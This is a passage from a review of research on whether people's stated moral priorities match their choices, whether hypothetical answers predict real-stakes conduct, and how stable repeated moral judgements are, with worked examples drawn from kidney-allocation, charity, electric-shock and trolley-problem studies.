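Morris and colleagues computed each correlation across one person's nine attributes, then averaged over people. About half of the participants in the home studies relied on a single attribute and could get a perfect correlation just by naming it, but excluding these participants changes the averages little. The averages were still 0.71, 0.80 and 0.42 across each person's three most heavily weighted attributes, so people knew more than just which attributes they had ignored.

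People were less accurate about their method, meaning how they combined the features. They identified the right one more often than the roughly 17% expected from guessing, but more than half got at least one shortcut wrong. Using stated strategies to check process accuracy is therefore risky, even for people who can say fairly well which features mattered.

Comparing choosers with observers is a tougher version of Nisbett and Wilson's test. Each observer watched all 100 choices made by one chooser and earned a bonus for describing them accurately. The observers' average correlation with the fitted weights was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below the choosers' 0.80 and 0.57. Choosers therefore had information that observers did not get from the choices alone.

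People may have drawn that information from what they already knew about themselves rather than from introspection. Someone could already know that they hate small homes, for example, and report that. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because people with more experience of such choices were no more accurate. The source hardly matters for learning people's priorities, since a correct answer is useful either way.

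The average correlation for homes surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict it, and their mean prediction was 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80 or higher. On average, they predicted that 36% of people would get the whole method right, which was almost exactly the actual share.

These choices were about homes and films, however, and few people are embarrassed to explain such choices. Morris and colleagues warn that people may be motivated to overlook or conceal biases in social choices. The instructions may also have improved accuracy by telling participants to pay attention to how they were choosing. Participants' accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and a questionnaire asking how well they knew themselves didn't predict who would be accurate.

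### When the choices are noisier than the reports

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, found a weaker match in another study of homes. In each of two sessions, one or two days apart, 239 people chose among three homes 14 times, then divided 100% among six attributes according to how much each had counted. The average correlation between these stated weights and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.54 in the first session and 0.53 in the second. These correlations are hard to compare with Morris and colleagues' figures because they were calculated across people for each attribute. They measure, for example, whether people whose choices depended more on commuting time also reported giving it more weight.

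The fitted weights were also the less stable of the two measures. Stated weights had an average correlation of 0.76 between sessions, compared with 0.47 for fitted weights. When two measurements both contain random error, their correlation can't reach 1 even if they measure exactly the same thing. The usual estimate of the limit is the square root of the product of their reliabilities:

√(0.76 × 0.47) ≈ 0.60

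The observed 0.53 is not far below that limit. The calculation is rough because it uses averages over six attributes and treats every change between sessions as error. Still, it suggests that much of the apparent lack of self-knowledge came from noise in the choices.

Predictions of new choices support this, since stated weights did almost as well as fitted ones. Within a session, fitted weights predicted about 93% of the choices used to estimate them, compared with about 83% for stated weights, which people typed in as percentages. For choices in the other session, fitted weights predicted about 83% and stated weights about 81%, where guessing would give 33%. The stated-weight predictions also relied on choice data, which Cash and Oppenheimer used to put each attribute's levels in the order that the person preferred.

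*What You Bring to the Table* (Farber, 2026), an undergraduate thesis on food choices, reports a contrary result. Only 12.9% of 471 people gave their top ranking to the attribute that mattered most in their choices, and about 11% would have done so by chance. But each person made only 27 choices between foods with nine attributes, which is weak evidence of which attribute mattered most. More than half of the participants followed no strategy that the analysis could identify.

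### Kidneys and charity

In an appendix to their five-session study of kidney allocation, Keswani and colleagues compared people's stated priorities with those fitted to their choices. The 132 people who finished every session had rated, ranked and described what mattered to them. The ratings ran from −3 to 3. The researchers ignored the signs and converted each person's ratings into shares of their total. They did the same with each feature's contribution to a logistic model of that person's choices, then measured the distance between the two sets of shares.

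The gap between stated priorities and choices was largest for the people who most reliably repeated their answers to the same comparison. This is surprising, since people with settled priorities should find them easier to report. Keswani and colleagues attribute this to consistent people using very few features but naming more as relevant, while less consistent people used many features and said so.

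For example, two people could give identical ratings even though one decides almost entirely by life-years and the other gives weight to many factors.

| | Rating | Rating as a share | Fitted share, consistent person | Fitted share, less consistent person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained | 3 | 30% | 80% | 24% |
| Dependents | 2 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Waiting time | 2 | 20% | 0% | 18% |
| Three other features, each | 1 | 10% | 0% | 10% |
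| Last two features, each | 0 | 0% | 0% | 4% |

The differences add up to 100 percentage points for the consistent person and 16 for the other. Yet the consistent person correctly ranked life-years first and dependents second. On Morris and colleagues' measure, this person's reported and fitted weights would correlate at 0.76, which looks like good self-knowledge.

The rating scale adds to the problem. The highest rating is 3 and the lowest above zero is 1, so nobody can report that one feature mattered twenty times as much as another. People who mostly use one feature and occasionally consider a few others cannot report this accurately.

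Rankings avoid this difficulty, which is probably why they showed no significant difference between consistent and inconsistent people (p = 0.65). A ranking contains only the order of the features, and everyone has to fill the same eight places, so nobody can overstate how many features they used. The written descriptions showed no significant difference either (p = 0.25), and the difference in ratings was borderline (p = 0.05). Keswani and colleagues did not compare people's reports with outsiders' guesses, so their results don't show how much people know about their own moral priorities overall.

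Research on generosity provides stronger evidence. Carlson, Yu and Crockett, in *Bridging self-report and choice modelling to investigate the accuracy of self-inferred preferences*, had 67 people make 52 choices between money for themselves and money for the Red Cross. Their model compares the two options as

ΔV = s − αc

where s is the amount for the participant, c is the amount for the charity, and α is the weight on the charity's money. Someone with an α of 0.5 treats a dollar for the Red Cross as worth 50 cents in their own pocket. Participants also made 52 choices between two gift cards for themselves. They reported how much they had wanted each reward by adjusting the proportions of two coloured bars, and 30 of them had also done so before making any choices.

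The reports correlated strongly with the fitted values of α, at 0.83 to 0.90 for both kinds of choice, whether people reported before or after choosing. People who reported before choosing can't have inferred their priorities from those choices, although they may have then chosen in a way that fit what they had said.

*Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection* (2023) describes five experiments with 2,191 people. Participants' reports of how much they wanted different outcomes correlated strongly with their choices and were more accurate than observers' inferences. When the researchers shifted participants' social preferences, the reports changed accordingly. But people whose motives departed from their own standards tended to give distorted reports of how much they wanted to benefit others.

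These results seem to conflict with Latané and Darley's finding that people misjudged an influence on their own moral behaviour. But that influence was a background circumstance that few people would regard as a reason for or against helping, whereas participants in the charity experiment reported how they traded off two sums of money they could see. People may know fairly well how they weigh the considerations in front of them and still not notice what else affects their choice. The charity task is also much simpler than a kidney comparison, with one trade-off instead of eight features.

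### Why a gap need not be the person's error

Priorities fitted to a person's choices depend on the model, which may not match how the person decides. Yet researchers usually treat them as the truth when comparing them with stated priorities.

A person might always choose the patient with more life-years to gain and consider dependents only to break a tie, much as one of the kidney interviewees did. If life-years take one of five values at random, two patients tie in only a fifth of comparisons, so dependents decide at most that share of the choices. The model will then give dependents a small share of the influence, even though the person may be describing their rule accurately when they say that dependents matter a great deal. The same could be true of some of the consistent people in the kidney study, since they too seemed to use few features and name more.

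Fitted priorities also depend on the range of values in the survey. Cash and Oppenheimer used a standard formula from market research for the importance of attribute j:

importance of j = 100 × (max Uⱼ − min Uⱼ) / Σᵢ (max Uᵢ − min Uᵢ)

Here Uⱼ is the set of scores a person gives to the attribute's levels. The numerator is the difference between the scores of the best and worst levels, and the denominator is the sum of these differences across all attributes. An attribute's calculated importance therefore rises if the researcher includes more extreme levels.

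Suppose a person's weights are 0.1 per life-year and 0.6 per dependent, and patients have up to three dependents.

| | Range of life-years | Largest effect of life-years | Largest effect of dependents | Importance of life-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide survey | 25 years | 2.5 | 1.8 | 58% |
| Narrow survey | 10 years | 1.0 | 1.8 | 36% |

If this person says that dependents matter more than life-years, the narrow survey supports the claim and the wide one contradicts it, even though the person's values are the same in both. Comparing the raw weights doesn't settle the question either, because they depend on the units. One dependent outweighs one life-year, but if the researcher measures life-years in decades, their weight becomes 1.0, which is more than the weight of one dependent.

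The contributions that Keswani and colleagues calculated also depend on how much each feature varies, because a feature with a given weight changes a model's predictions more when it varies more. When they asked participants to rate how a "relative increase" in each feature had influenced them, they did not say how large an increase. One participant could have imagined a single extra year of life, and another an increase across the whole range in the survey.

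Asking people for an exchange rate would avoid this problem, because a rate of six life-years to one dependent stays the same whatever the range. However, many of the kidney interviewees could not put numbers on their priorities.

People's preference between two options can change with the other options on offer. Hao and Lewis (2024) studied these choice reversals in ethical decisions and found that differences in how individuals rank the attributes partly explain who reverses. When people do reverse, weights fitted to their choices from one set of options may not describe their choices from another, and their stated priorities can't match both sets of choices.

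### What people may mean by a stated priority

Suppose a participant's choices clearly favour slimmer patients, but she rates obesity as having had no influence. She could be misreporting how she chose, saying that obesity ought not to count, or trying to seem fair, to the researcher or to herself.

If a participant's rating reports how she chose, and the model suits her way of deciding, then her choices are the right evidence to check the rating against. Most of the studies above asked for such a report. Keswani and colleagues asked how much influence each feature had on "your decisions", and Cash and Oppenheimer told participants to think back over their choices instead of judging afresh what was important. But people may not answer the intended question, however it is worded, as the confusion in the kidney interviews showed.

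If the rating is a view about how one ought to choose, her choices can't show that it is wrong, because she may believe that obesity should not count and fail to live up to that belief. Researchers can instead ask her separately how she chose and how one should choose, or show her the weight that her choices imply and see how she responds. She might want to change her choices or decide that obesity matters after all. Morris and colleagues asked people which method one should use for choosing homes and films, but have not analysed the answers.

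The reasons people give for moral judgements can be ambiguous. Someone may give a reason because they endorse the judgement on reflection, without claiming that the reason caused it. *Awareness of Unawareness* reviews the evidence that people mistake such reflection for the cause of their judgements, and finds that evidence problematic.

If a person uses her ratings to present herself well, they should be least accurate where the truth is unflattering. *Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection* found that pattern among people whose motives departed from their own standards. That finding alone can't show whether they were misleading the researchers or themselves. Changing who will see the answers would help distinguish these, because the audience should matter more to people who are trying to impress others than to people who are misleading themselves.

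A hospital that wants to follow the participant's priorities should respond differently to each of these possibilities. If she misremembered how she chose, the fitted weight on obesity is the better guide. If she was saying what she thinks is right, the hospital should leave obesity out, because the fitted weight reflects a tendency she rejects. If she wanted to look fair, her rating is weak evidence of her values, though it may still be sincere.

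## From hypothetical choices to real conduct

A person may act differently once somebody could get hurt, even if their stated priorities match their survey choices perfectly. Experiments that compare hypothetical choices with real-stakes ones can test whether average behaviour shifts, or whether a person's hypothetical choice predicts what that person will do. It is easy to mistake a result on one of these questions for a result on the other.

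Suppose 34 of 100 people say they would refuse to harm one victim to spare five, but only 16 refuse when the victims are real. The overall refusal rate has fallen, but people's answers may still help predict who refuses. If all 16 come from the original 34, then 47% of the people who said they would refuse do so, and nobody else does. If the 16 are spread evenly between those who said they would refuse and those who didn't, 16% of each group refuses, and a person's answer doesn't help predict what they will do.

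### Money against a stranger's pain

FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, gave each participant £20 and 20 chances to spend up to £1 on weakening or stopping an electric shock to another person. A random draw could multiply the money they had left by up to ten. Participants met the other person, felt a mild shock, and watched the other person's hand on video after each decision. The other person was working for the researchers, who had filmed the shocks beforehand. A separate group read a short description of the situation and said what they would do.

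The 20 people who faced the real version kept an average of £12.52, and all of them kept something. The 26 who imagined it kept an average of £1.53. When the researchers described the experiment to 88 other people, 74% wrongly predicted that people would do less harm if the shocks were real.

Some of the £11 gap may come from the form of the question, which differed between the two groups. In the written version, participants said whether they would spend their £20 to stop all the shocks or keep the money. The published average and spread are exactly what would result if two of the 26 kept everything and the other 24 kept nothing. In the real version, people could compromise by paying for a milder shock.

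A second experiment helps to separate these explanations. FeldmanHall and colleagues tried three more imaginary versions:

- a longer written description;
- the full 20 decisions on a computer;
- the same 20 decisions after meeting the other person and feeling the sample shock, with only the money and the later shocks left to the imagination.

People kept more at each step. In the last version, the amount they kept did not differ detectably from the amount kept when the choice was real (p = 0.91). With only 15 people in one group and 20 in the other, a difference of about £3 could easily have gone unnoticed, but not one of £11.

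People behaved selfishly even without real money or real pain, as long as the imaginary version was detailed enough and used the same format. This is a reason to distrust one-paragraph survey questions and to put somewhat more trust in elaborate ones.

Some participants may have kept money because they doubted the shocks were real. FeldmanHall and colleagues excluded four people who said so and found no significant link between doubt and money kept among the rest, but 20 people are too few to rule one out. Since nobody took part in both a real and an imaginary version, the experiment also can't show whether the people who are most generous in imagination are the most generous in practice.

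### Shocks to mice and to people

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, staged a real-life trolley problem with two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter told each student that the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse actually received a shock. Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 16% let the five mice be shocked, compared with 34% of the 83 students who only read about the situation.

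One or two weeks before the mouse experiment, the students had rated ten hypothetical trolley-style dilemmas on a five-point scale. Among students who only imagined the mice, the odds of pressing the button were 2.14 times as high for each extra point of approval for sacrificing one to save several. Among students who faced real cages, the odds were 1.35 times as high per point, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). Bostyn and colleagues concluded that research on hypothetical dilemmas has "little predictive value for actual behavior".

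The data don't support such a firm conclusion. Working back from the published test gives a plausible range of about 0.7 to 2.7 for the real-cage multiplier, which includes 2.14. Only about 31 students let the five mice be shocked, which leaves little variation to predict. Evans and Brandt (2019) compared the two multipliers directly and found no significant difference. In their reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted that the study had far too few participants for that test, but maintained that any link with real behaviour was small.

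Many students also had doubts about the set-up. On average they were 55% sure that no shock would come, so they were choosing between possible harms instead of certain ones. Leaving out the 12 who were completely sure of this did not change the results.

The imaginary dilemmas did predict how students experienced the real choice. Those who had approved more of sacrificing one to save several pressed the button sooner and reported less doubt and discomfort. Plunkett and Greene (2019), in *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*, object that researchers use such dilemmas mainly to learn why nearly everyone judges two similar cases differently, such as diverting a trolley and pushing a man in front of it, rather than to predict what individuals will do. Their argument supports using the dilemmas in psychology, but doesn't help anyone who wants to model what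 a particular person would do.

The best evidence about individuals comes from a later experiment with human victims, reported in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2025). In it, 794 people faced three volunteers who were working with the researchers. Two of the volunteers would get a real shock, painful but safe, unless the participant chose to have the third shocked instead. Participants' answers to a set of hypothetical dilemmas two weeks earlier "moderately predict" what they did. Bostyn's essay for general readers, *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, calls the connection "only very modest". Either way, there is a link, contrary to the mouse study's conclusion, but it is too weak to predict with confidence what any one person will do.

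After watching the shocks, participants faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mainly to share the pain more equally. Bostyn reports that the first decision did not predict the second, so a questionnaire from two weeks before can hardly be expected to do much better. The link between questionnaire answers and conduct may therefore be weak partly because conduct depended on who had already suffered. A participant who believed in taking turns would follow a stable rule and still choose differently each time. This person's choices would appear as noise in a model whose only feature is the number of victims.

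*Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes the evidence on predicting behaviour as "rather mixed". Another reason it gives for weak results is that many studies measured the hypothetical answer, the real behaviour or both only once, and single measurements contain a lot of error.

In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) measured both hypothetical choices and choices with real stakes several times. He went back to 301 people who had answered six imaginary trolley problems four to five years earlier and gave them 15 new ones, in which the trolley destroyed other participants' $1 bonuses. One scenario, chosen at random, determined which bonuses were actually lost. People who had always saved the larger number of lives in the earlier dilemmas were 13 percentage points more likely to save the larger number of bonuses every time.

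However, the link was weaker in the scenarios that matter most. Some of Dickinson's scenarios had bonuses on only one track, so saving them required no sacrifice. In the true trolley problems, which had bonuses on both tracks, the difference fell to 7 points and was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The two sets of dilemmas also differed in subject, since the hypothetical ones were about lives and the real ones were about dollars.

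These experiments differ in whether the chooser stood to gain, which affects how far they apply to decisions about kidneys and cars. In the study by FeldmanHall and colleagues, participants profited from someone else's pain, and the average changed by £11, a large shift. In the mouse study, the chooser gained nothing from either option, and the average shifted by 18 points. Someone deciding which of two strangers gets a kidney also gains nothing from either option, so the £11 gap is a poor guide to how much answers to the kidney survey would change if the kidney were real. No experiment has directly tested how much those answers would change.

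### Approving of a car and buying it

People can also endorse a policy that they wouldn't follow themselves. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, who later worked on the Moral Machine, found this in six online surveys of 1,928 Americans, reported in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016). In the first, 76% thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants wanted other people to have cars that minimise deaths, but for themselves they preferred a car that protects its passengers.

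All of these choices were hypothetical, since nobody bought a car. The gap is therefore between answers to "which rule should cars follow?" and "which car would you buy?", not between imagined and real conduct, and people can answer the two questions differently without contradicting themselves. The table gives an imaginary driver's yearly risk of dying in a crash, per million people.

| | Everyone else's car minimises deaths | Everyone else's car protects its passengers |
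|---|---|---|
| Your car minimises deaths | 10 | 16 |
| Your car protects its passengers | 8 | 14 |

You lower your own risk by 2 if you buy the protective car, whatever others do. But if everyone buys one, everyone's risk is 14 instead of 10. An entirely selfish person who understood the table would vote for a rule that all cars minimise deaths, but would buy the protective car if there were no such rule.

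A law could solve this problem, but Bonnefon and colleagues found that people resisted one. On a scale from 0 to 100, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without government regulation and 21 if regulation required the car to minimise deaths. If self-driving cars prevent most crashes, a rule that discourages people from buying them could lead to more deaths than it prevents.

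A car maker would get opposite designs from a model trained on people's moral answers and a model trained on their purchases. In the Moral Machine, people mostly judge as bystanders, so their answers are evidence of the rule they want for everyone but weak evidence of what they would buy. Sales of cars that prioritize their passengers would not prove that the bystanders were insincere.

### Why hypothetical answers differ

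In FeldmanHall and colleagues' experiment, the gap between hypothetical and real choices was probably not mainly caused by the lack of a real cost. That is the most obvious explanation, since someone can say they would give up £20 without losing any money. The direct test is to change only the stakes, which the last imaginary version of the experiment came close to doing, and they found no detectable difference.

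Missing detail explains their results better. People who read a short description have to imagine the money, the other person and the pain. FeldmanHall and colleagues suggest that the rule against hurting people then dominates because it is the most salient thing left. Studies in virtual reality offer some support. Bostyn and colleagues note that people who saw dilemmas as vivid virtual scenes, with nobody at risk, were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several than people who read the same dilemmas. The mouse experiment found a shift in the same direction.

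Another possible cause is the wish to look good. After the mouse study, Bostyn told Medical Xpress (2018) that in hypothetical judgements people may be free to choose whatever is "most socially acceptable", since they don't have to live with the result. This explanation fits the study less well than it seems to, because an experimenter stayed in the room while students faced the real cages, which gave them at least as much reason to worry about appearances as the students who answered a written question. But people also want to think well of themselves, even without an audience.

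Researchers can test for image concerns by changing how visible a choice is. Roland Bénabou, Armin Falk and colleagues did this in *Eliciting Moral Preferences* (2020). The idea behind their model is that a person picks a good deed over a sum of money m when

v + μR > m

Here v is the value the person places on the deed itself, R is the improvement in their image from doing it, and μ is how much they care about that image. Suppose m is €100 and the image benefit μR is worth €30. Everyone with a v above €70 will then do the good deed, and a researcher who takes the choice at face value will conclude that they all value it at more than €100. (These numbers are invented.)

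The size of the error also depends on how the researcher asks. With a direct question, people choose between one sum of money and the good deed. With a price list, they make that choice for many sums, and the researcher carries out one of their choices at random. Bénabou and colleagues' model predicts that image concerns inflate generosity more under the direct question when those concerns are weak, and more under the price list when they are strong. People who care a great deal about their image can turn down higher and higher sums on a list, but they can refuse only once when asked a single question.

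In a test of the model, nearly 700 people chose between money for themselves and a €350 donation expected to save one life. The results showed the predicted reversal. The model also predicts that, when image matters enough, some people will refuse every sum on the list. They would appear to hold an absolute moral rule, though they would be refusing partly for the sake of their image.

These choices involved real money and real donations, so real stakes don't remove the wish to look good. Two careful experiments can also measure different moral preferences in similar people just because the question formats differ.

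### Asking people to answer as if it were real

When researchers can't give a choice real consequences, they sometimes tell participants before the questions that people tend to answer differently when nothing is at stake, and ask them to choose as they would in real life. This is called a "cheap talk" script.

Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2026), in *Do we say what we do?*, tested such a script in the organ transplant policy survey where they had found no average penalty for taboo trade-offs. They randomly assigned respondents to see no script, the script, or the script and a follow-up question about it. They analysed 651 respondents, after dropping some to balance education levels between the groups. The table shows how much more people would pay in health premiums, in euros a month, as implied by their choices. The two figures for non-religious people who saw the script are derived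 from the published estimates.

| | No script | Script | Script and question |
|---|---|---|---|
| To save 100 lives | 3.72 | 2.79 | 2.39 |
| To avoid a taboo trade-off, religious people | 3.79 | −0.57 | 0.70 |
| To avoid a taboo trade-off, non-religious people | −2.90 | 1.37 | 2.03 |

The script reduced what people would pay to save lives by a quarter to a third. It had no significant effect on what they would pay for patients' quality of life, which was about €21 without the script. Nor did it reduce the average amount people would pay to avoid a taboo trade-off, which was close to zero to begin with. (A negative amount means that people leaned towards the taboo option.)

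Religious respondents are the exception, because the amount they would pay to avoid a taboo trade-off fell by three to four euros. Smeele and colleagues interpret this as religious people starting to consider the financial cost, and describe non-religious respondents as largely unaffected. But their estimates imply that the amount for non-religious respondents rose by four to five euros. Both changes narrowed the difference between the groups, and considering the cost wouldn't explain why non-religious people became more reluctant to trade lives for money. Judging by the standard errors, neither change would be very convincing on its own.

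It is also unclear whether the script made any answer more accurate, because Smeele and colleagues had no real payments to compare with the answers. They warn against assuming that the lower figures correct a bias. A script that tells people about exaggerated answers may simply lead them to give smaller ones. The best reason to suspect exaggeration is a 2012 experiment they cite, in which Olof Johansson-Stenman and Henrik Svedsäter found that people overstated what they would pay for a moral cause but not for an ordinary private good.

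### Whether conduct shows what people really want

Many economists would resolve these disagreements by trusting what people do over what they say. A person can claim to value a stranger's welfare, the environment and their own savings all at once without giving anything up, but a real choice forces them to sacrifice something. If they keep £12 and let a stranger suffer, they have shown that they were willing to sacrifice the stranger's welfare for the money, whatever they said beforehand.

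A researcher who wants to predict how many people will buy a car or donate to a charity should trust purchases and donations over surveys. Purchases and donations are weaker evidence of what people value, because choices have causes other than values. Consistency doesn't show that choices reflect values either, since someone who gives in to temptation every time can pass the standard test for consistent choices, the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP).

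Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are preferences revealed?*, distinguish the preferences that would explain a person's actions from those that represent the person's actual interests. They list five conditions in which the two are likely to come apart:

- people accept a default instead of choosing;
- the decision is complex;
- they have little experience of it;
- somebody is marketing an option to them;
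- the costs and benefits fall at different times.

The main example is retirement saving. Far more employees join a pension plan when their employer enrols them automatically than when they have to sign up, although both groups are free to choose. The enrolment method is unlikely to have changed how much they care about old age.

Several of these conditions also apply to the shock experiments. Almost nobody has experience of redirecting electricity from one victim to another. Students had 20 seconds to decide about the mice, and a student who froze was recorded as having let five mice be shocked, just like one who refused on principle to harm the sixth. In the experiment with human victims, one participant preferred to leave the outcome to fate to avoid responsibility for it. Participants also had only two options, and they could not choose to take the shock themselves. Bostyn noticed that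 students who pressed the button often seemed apologetic afterwards. They may have thought they had done wrong, or thought they had done right but regretted the harm, and the button press doesn't show which.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2024) describe the same difficulty for machine learning in *The Inversion Problem*. An algorithm learns to predict behaviour, but its designers often want to know about a mental state that the behaviour only partly reflects. A recommender system predicts clicks, but its designers want to know what users like, and people click mindlessly. A model trained on a radiologist's diagnoses also learns the mistakes the radiologist made when tired, but a hospital would rather have the radiologist's considered judgement. More data of the same kind won't fix this, because it only makes the model better at predicting the same clicks and diagnoses, including the mistaken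 ones. The designers need a theory of how the mental state leads to the behaviour, so that they can infer the mental state from the behaviour.

Even when real kidneys are at stake, a transplant committee's decisions can be a poor record of what its members thought was fair. If the committee met late in the day and tended to approve whichever patient it discussed first, a model trained on its decisions would learn to favour the first patient. But this difficulty of inferring values from behaviour, called the inversion problem, also applies to survey answers, which people can give just as mindlessly. It is therefore no reason to trust what people say over what they do.

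Economists reasonably object that if researchers may dismiss conduct whenever it looks like a mistake, they can easily replace other people's values with their own. A researcher who thinks people ought to be generous, for example, will be tempted to call every selfish choice a mistake. Researchers therefore need evidence of a mistake that doesn't depend on disliking the result. Beshears and colleagues suggest several sources, including choices people make actively instead of by default, choices they make after gaining experience, and what they report wanting. Researchers can therefore use conduct to correct what people say about their priorities, and can also use those statements to help identify which conduct to trust.

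Some of this evidence can come from choices that cost money. Suppose that, a day before the experiment, FeldmanHall and colleagues had let participants pay a small fee to commit to spending the whole £20 on stopping the shocks. Someone who paid the fee would be treating their later wish to keep the money as a temptation. Someone who declined and then kept £12 would give no such sign, and the economist's interpretation of that choice would be much more plausible. Both people might have kept the same amount in the original experiment, and a model fitted to that amount alone would assign them the same weight on a stranger's pain.

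## Whether people give the same answer twice

In most moral surveys, people answer each question once, so anyone who fits a model to the answers has to assume that people would answer the same way on another day. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by repeatedly asking the same people to choose between the same kidney patients over two weeks.

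Participants could complete up to ten sessions of 60 comparisons. Every session included the same six comparisons, reshuffled as in the later five-session survey. In a small study, people saw each of the six once per session. In a larger study, they saw each one twice per session, or up to 20 times in all. The researchers measured response stability, the share of times a person gave their more frequent answer to a repeated comparison. Someone who chose the same patient 8 times out of 10 was 80% stable.

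Three of the six comparisons were meant to be easy and the other three to divide people. The results of the larger study cover the 52 of 82 recruits who gave at least 300 answers.

| Comparison | Split of all answers between the two patients | Average response stability |
|---|---|---|
| Three easy comparisons | 99 to 1, or more lopsided | 99.0% to 99.6% |
| Divisive comparison 1 | 63 to 37 | 85.8% |
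| Divisive comparison 2 | 53 to 47 | 86.4% |
| Divisive comparison 3 | 72 to 28 | 87.9% |

People almost never changed their answers to the easy comparisons. On the divisive ones, 12 to 14% of answers differed from the person's usual choice. In the small study, with 19 people, only one comparison really divided participants, and about 10% of answers to it differed from the person's usual choice. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 18%, higher than its results for the individual comparisons. Only 5 of the 52 people in the larger study never changed an answer to any of the six comparisons.

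Participants split almost evenly on the second divisive comparison, but most had a usual answer and disagreed with one another about which patient to choose. If they had been guessing, their answers would have been only about 59% stable over 20 showings.

In their five-session survey of 404 people, Keswani and colleagues found that participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time on average, depending on which patients they were comparing. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other.

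Answers to other kinds of moral question are about as unsteady. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five, then asked them again about a week later. On a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", 8 to 20% of people crossed the midpoint, depending on the dilemma, and those who crossed it moved 3.6 points on average. Rehren's thesis, *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020), found similar stability in two questionnaires about general moral statements.

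### Close calls

Carelessness doesn't explain most of the changed answers in the kidney studies. Boerstler and colleagues asked participants in the larger study to confirm every choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. Unusual answers also took longer than usual ones, such as 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on the second divisive comparison. The number of features to compare doesn't explain the changes by itself either. In one of the easy comparisons the patients differed on all five features, and answers were still 99% stable.

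The best predictor of whether a person gave the same answer twice was how close the two patients' scores were under that person's own fitted weights. On the divisive comparisons, the gap between the scores correlated with stability at 0.43. Part of this correlation comes from how the researchers fitted the weights. They used all of a person's answers, including the repeated ones, so wavering on a comparison pulls the two scores together. Keswani and colleagues left the repeated comparisons out when they fitted the weights and still found that people wavered more on close calls.

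The Bradley-Terry model predicts that people will sometimes answer the same comparison differently, even if their weights stay the same. Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time acts as if one patient's score were 1.8 higher than the other's. A changed answer to a hard comparison is therefore not, on its own, a sign that someone's priorities have changed.

### What unsteady answers do to accuracy

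Suppose someone gives their usual answer to a comparison 86% of the time. A model that always predicts the usual answer will be right 86% of the time, and no model can do better on this comparison unless it has information about what made the person waver on a particular day.

Two of the person's own answers agree even less often. They match if both are the usual answer or both are the unusual one:

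0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.76

So a researcher who records one answer and uses it to predict the next will be right only 76% of the time. At 80% stability, about the average for the least stable comparison in the five-session survey, the figure falls to 68%.

These figures describe one person. In a group with the same average, repeated answers can agree at a different rate. If half the group never change their answers and the other half give their usual answer 72% of the time, the average is still 86%, but two answers from the same person agree 80% of the time on average.

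A model's error rate should be judged against this ceiling. In the larger of Boerstler and colleagues' studies, stability averaged 93% across the six repeated comparisons. The best models that Cousins and colleagues tested on kidney comparisons predicted about 90% of answers. If randomly drawn comparisons are about as hard as the six repeated ones, those models have little room to improve, whether or not they accurately describe how people decide.

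Unsteady answers also make the weights harder to learn. Easy comparisons reveal little about how much of one thing someone would trade for another, because many sets of weights predict the same choice. Close comparisons are more informative, but they are also where people waver most. If a procedure discards every set of weights inconsistent with an answer, a single untypical answer could make it discard the right set.

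Response stability also makes people look steadier than they are. A person's more frequent answer always makes up at least half of their answers, and chance usually pushes it above half. Someone who answered by flipping a coin would score about 62% on average over ten showings, and about 66% over six. The bias nearly disappears for people who are 80% stable or more. Researchers could avoid it by reporting how often pairs of a person's answers agree, which averages 50% for a coin-flipper regardless of the number of showings.

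### Whether the weights change too

Someone can change a few answers while keeping the same priorities. To check whether the priorities had changed, both groups of researchers fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions.

In Boerstler and colleagues' larger study, two models of the same person from different sessions agreed on an average of 80% of all possible comparisons, while models of different people agreed on 73%. The difference between these figures is not a fair measure of how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers, because the researchers fitted each same-person model to a single session of 60 answers but fitted the models of different people to all of each person's sessions. With only 60 answers each, two models will differ by chance even if the person hasn't changed.

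To allow for this, the researchers simulated people who followed a strict rule without error. The simulated people's session models agreed 89% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues treat the gap between 80% and 89% as evidence that real participants changed how they decided. But real people with constant weights would still waver on close calls, which would also lower the agreement between their session models. A better baseline would simulate people with constant weights who waver as often as the participants did.

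Keswani and colleagues corrected for chance agreement between models instead. They had two sessions' models predict 10,000 random comparisons, and calculated

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 80% of the comparisons and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Model stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). Random wavering around constant weights wouldn't produce this decline, so the decline is better evidence that some priorities drifted, though the drift was small.

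They then divided participants at the median of each measure, which gave four groups:

| | Steadier models | Less steady models |
|---|---|---|
| Steadier answers | 147 people | 49 people |
| Less steady answers | 55 people | 153 people |

Both groups with steadier answers came to rely more on their most important feature over the sessions. The 55 people with unsteady answers but steady models used many features throughout and changed little. This is consistent with having fixed weights but facing many choices between nearly equal options. The 153 people who were unsteady on both measures also used many features, but the weights fitted to their answers changed from session to session. They answered faster than the 55, so some of them may have been less careful.

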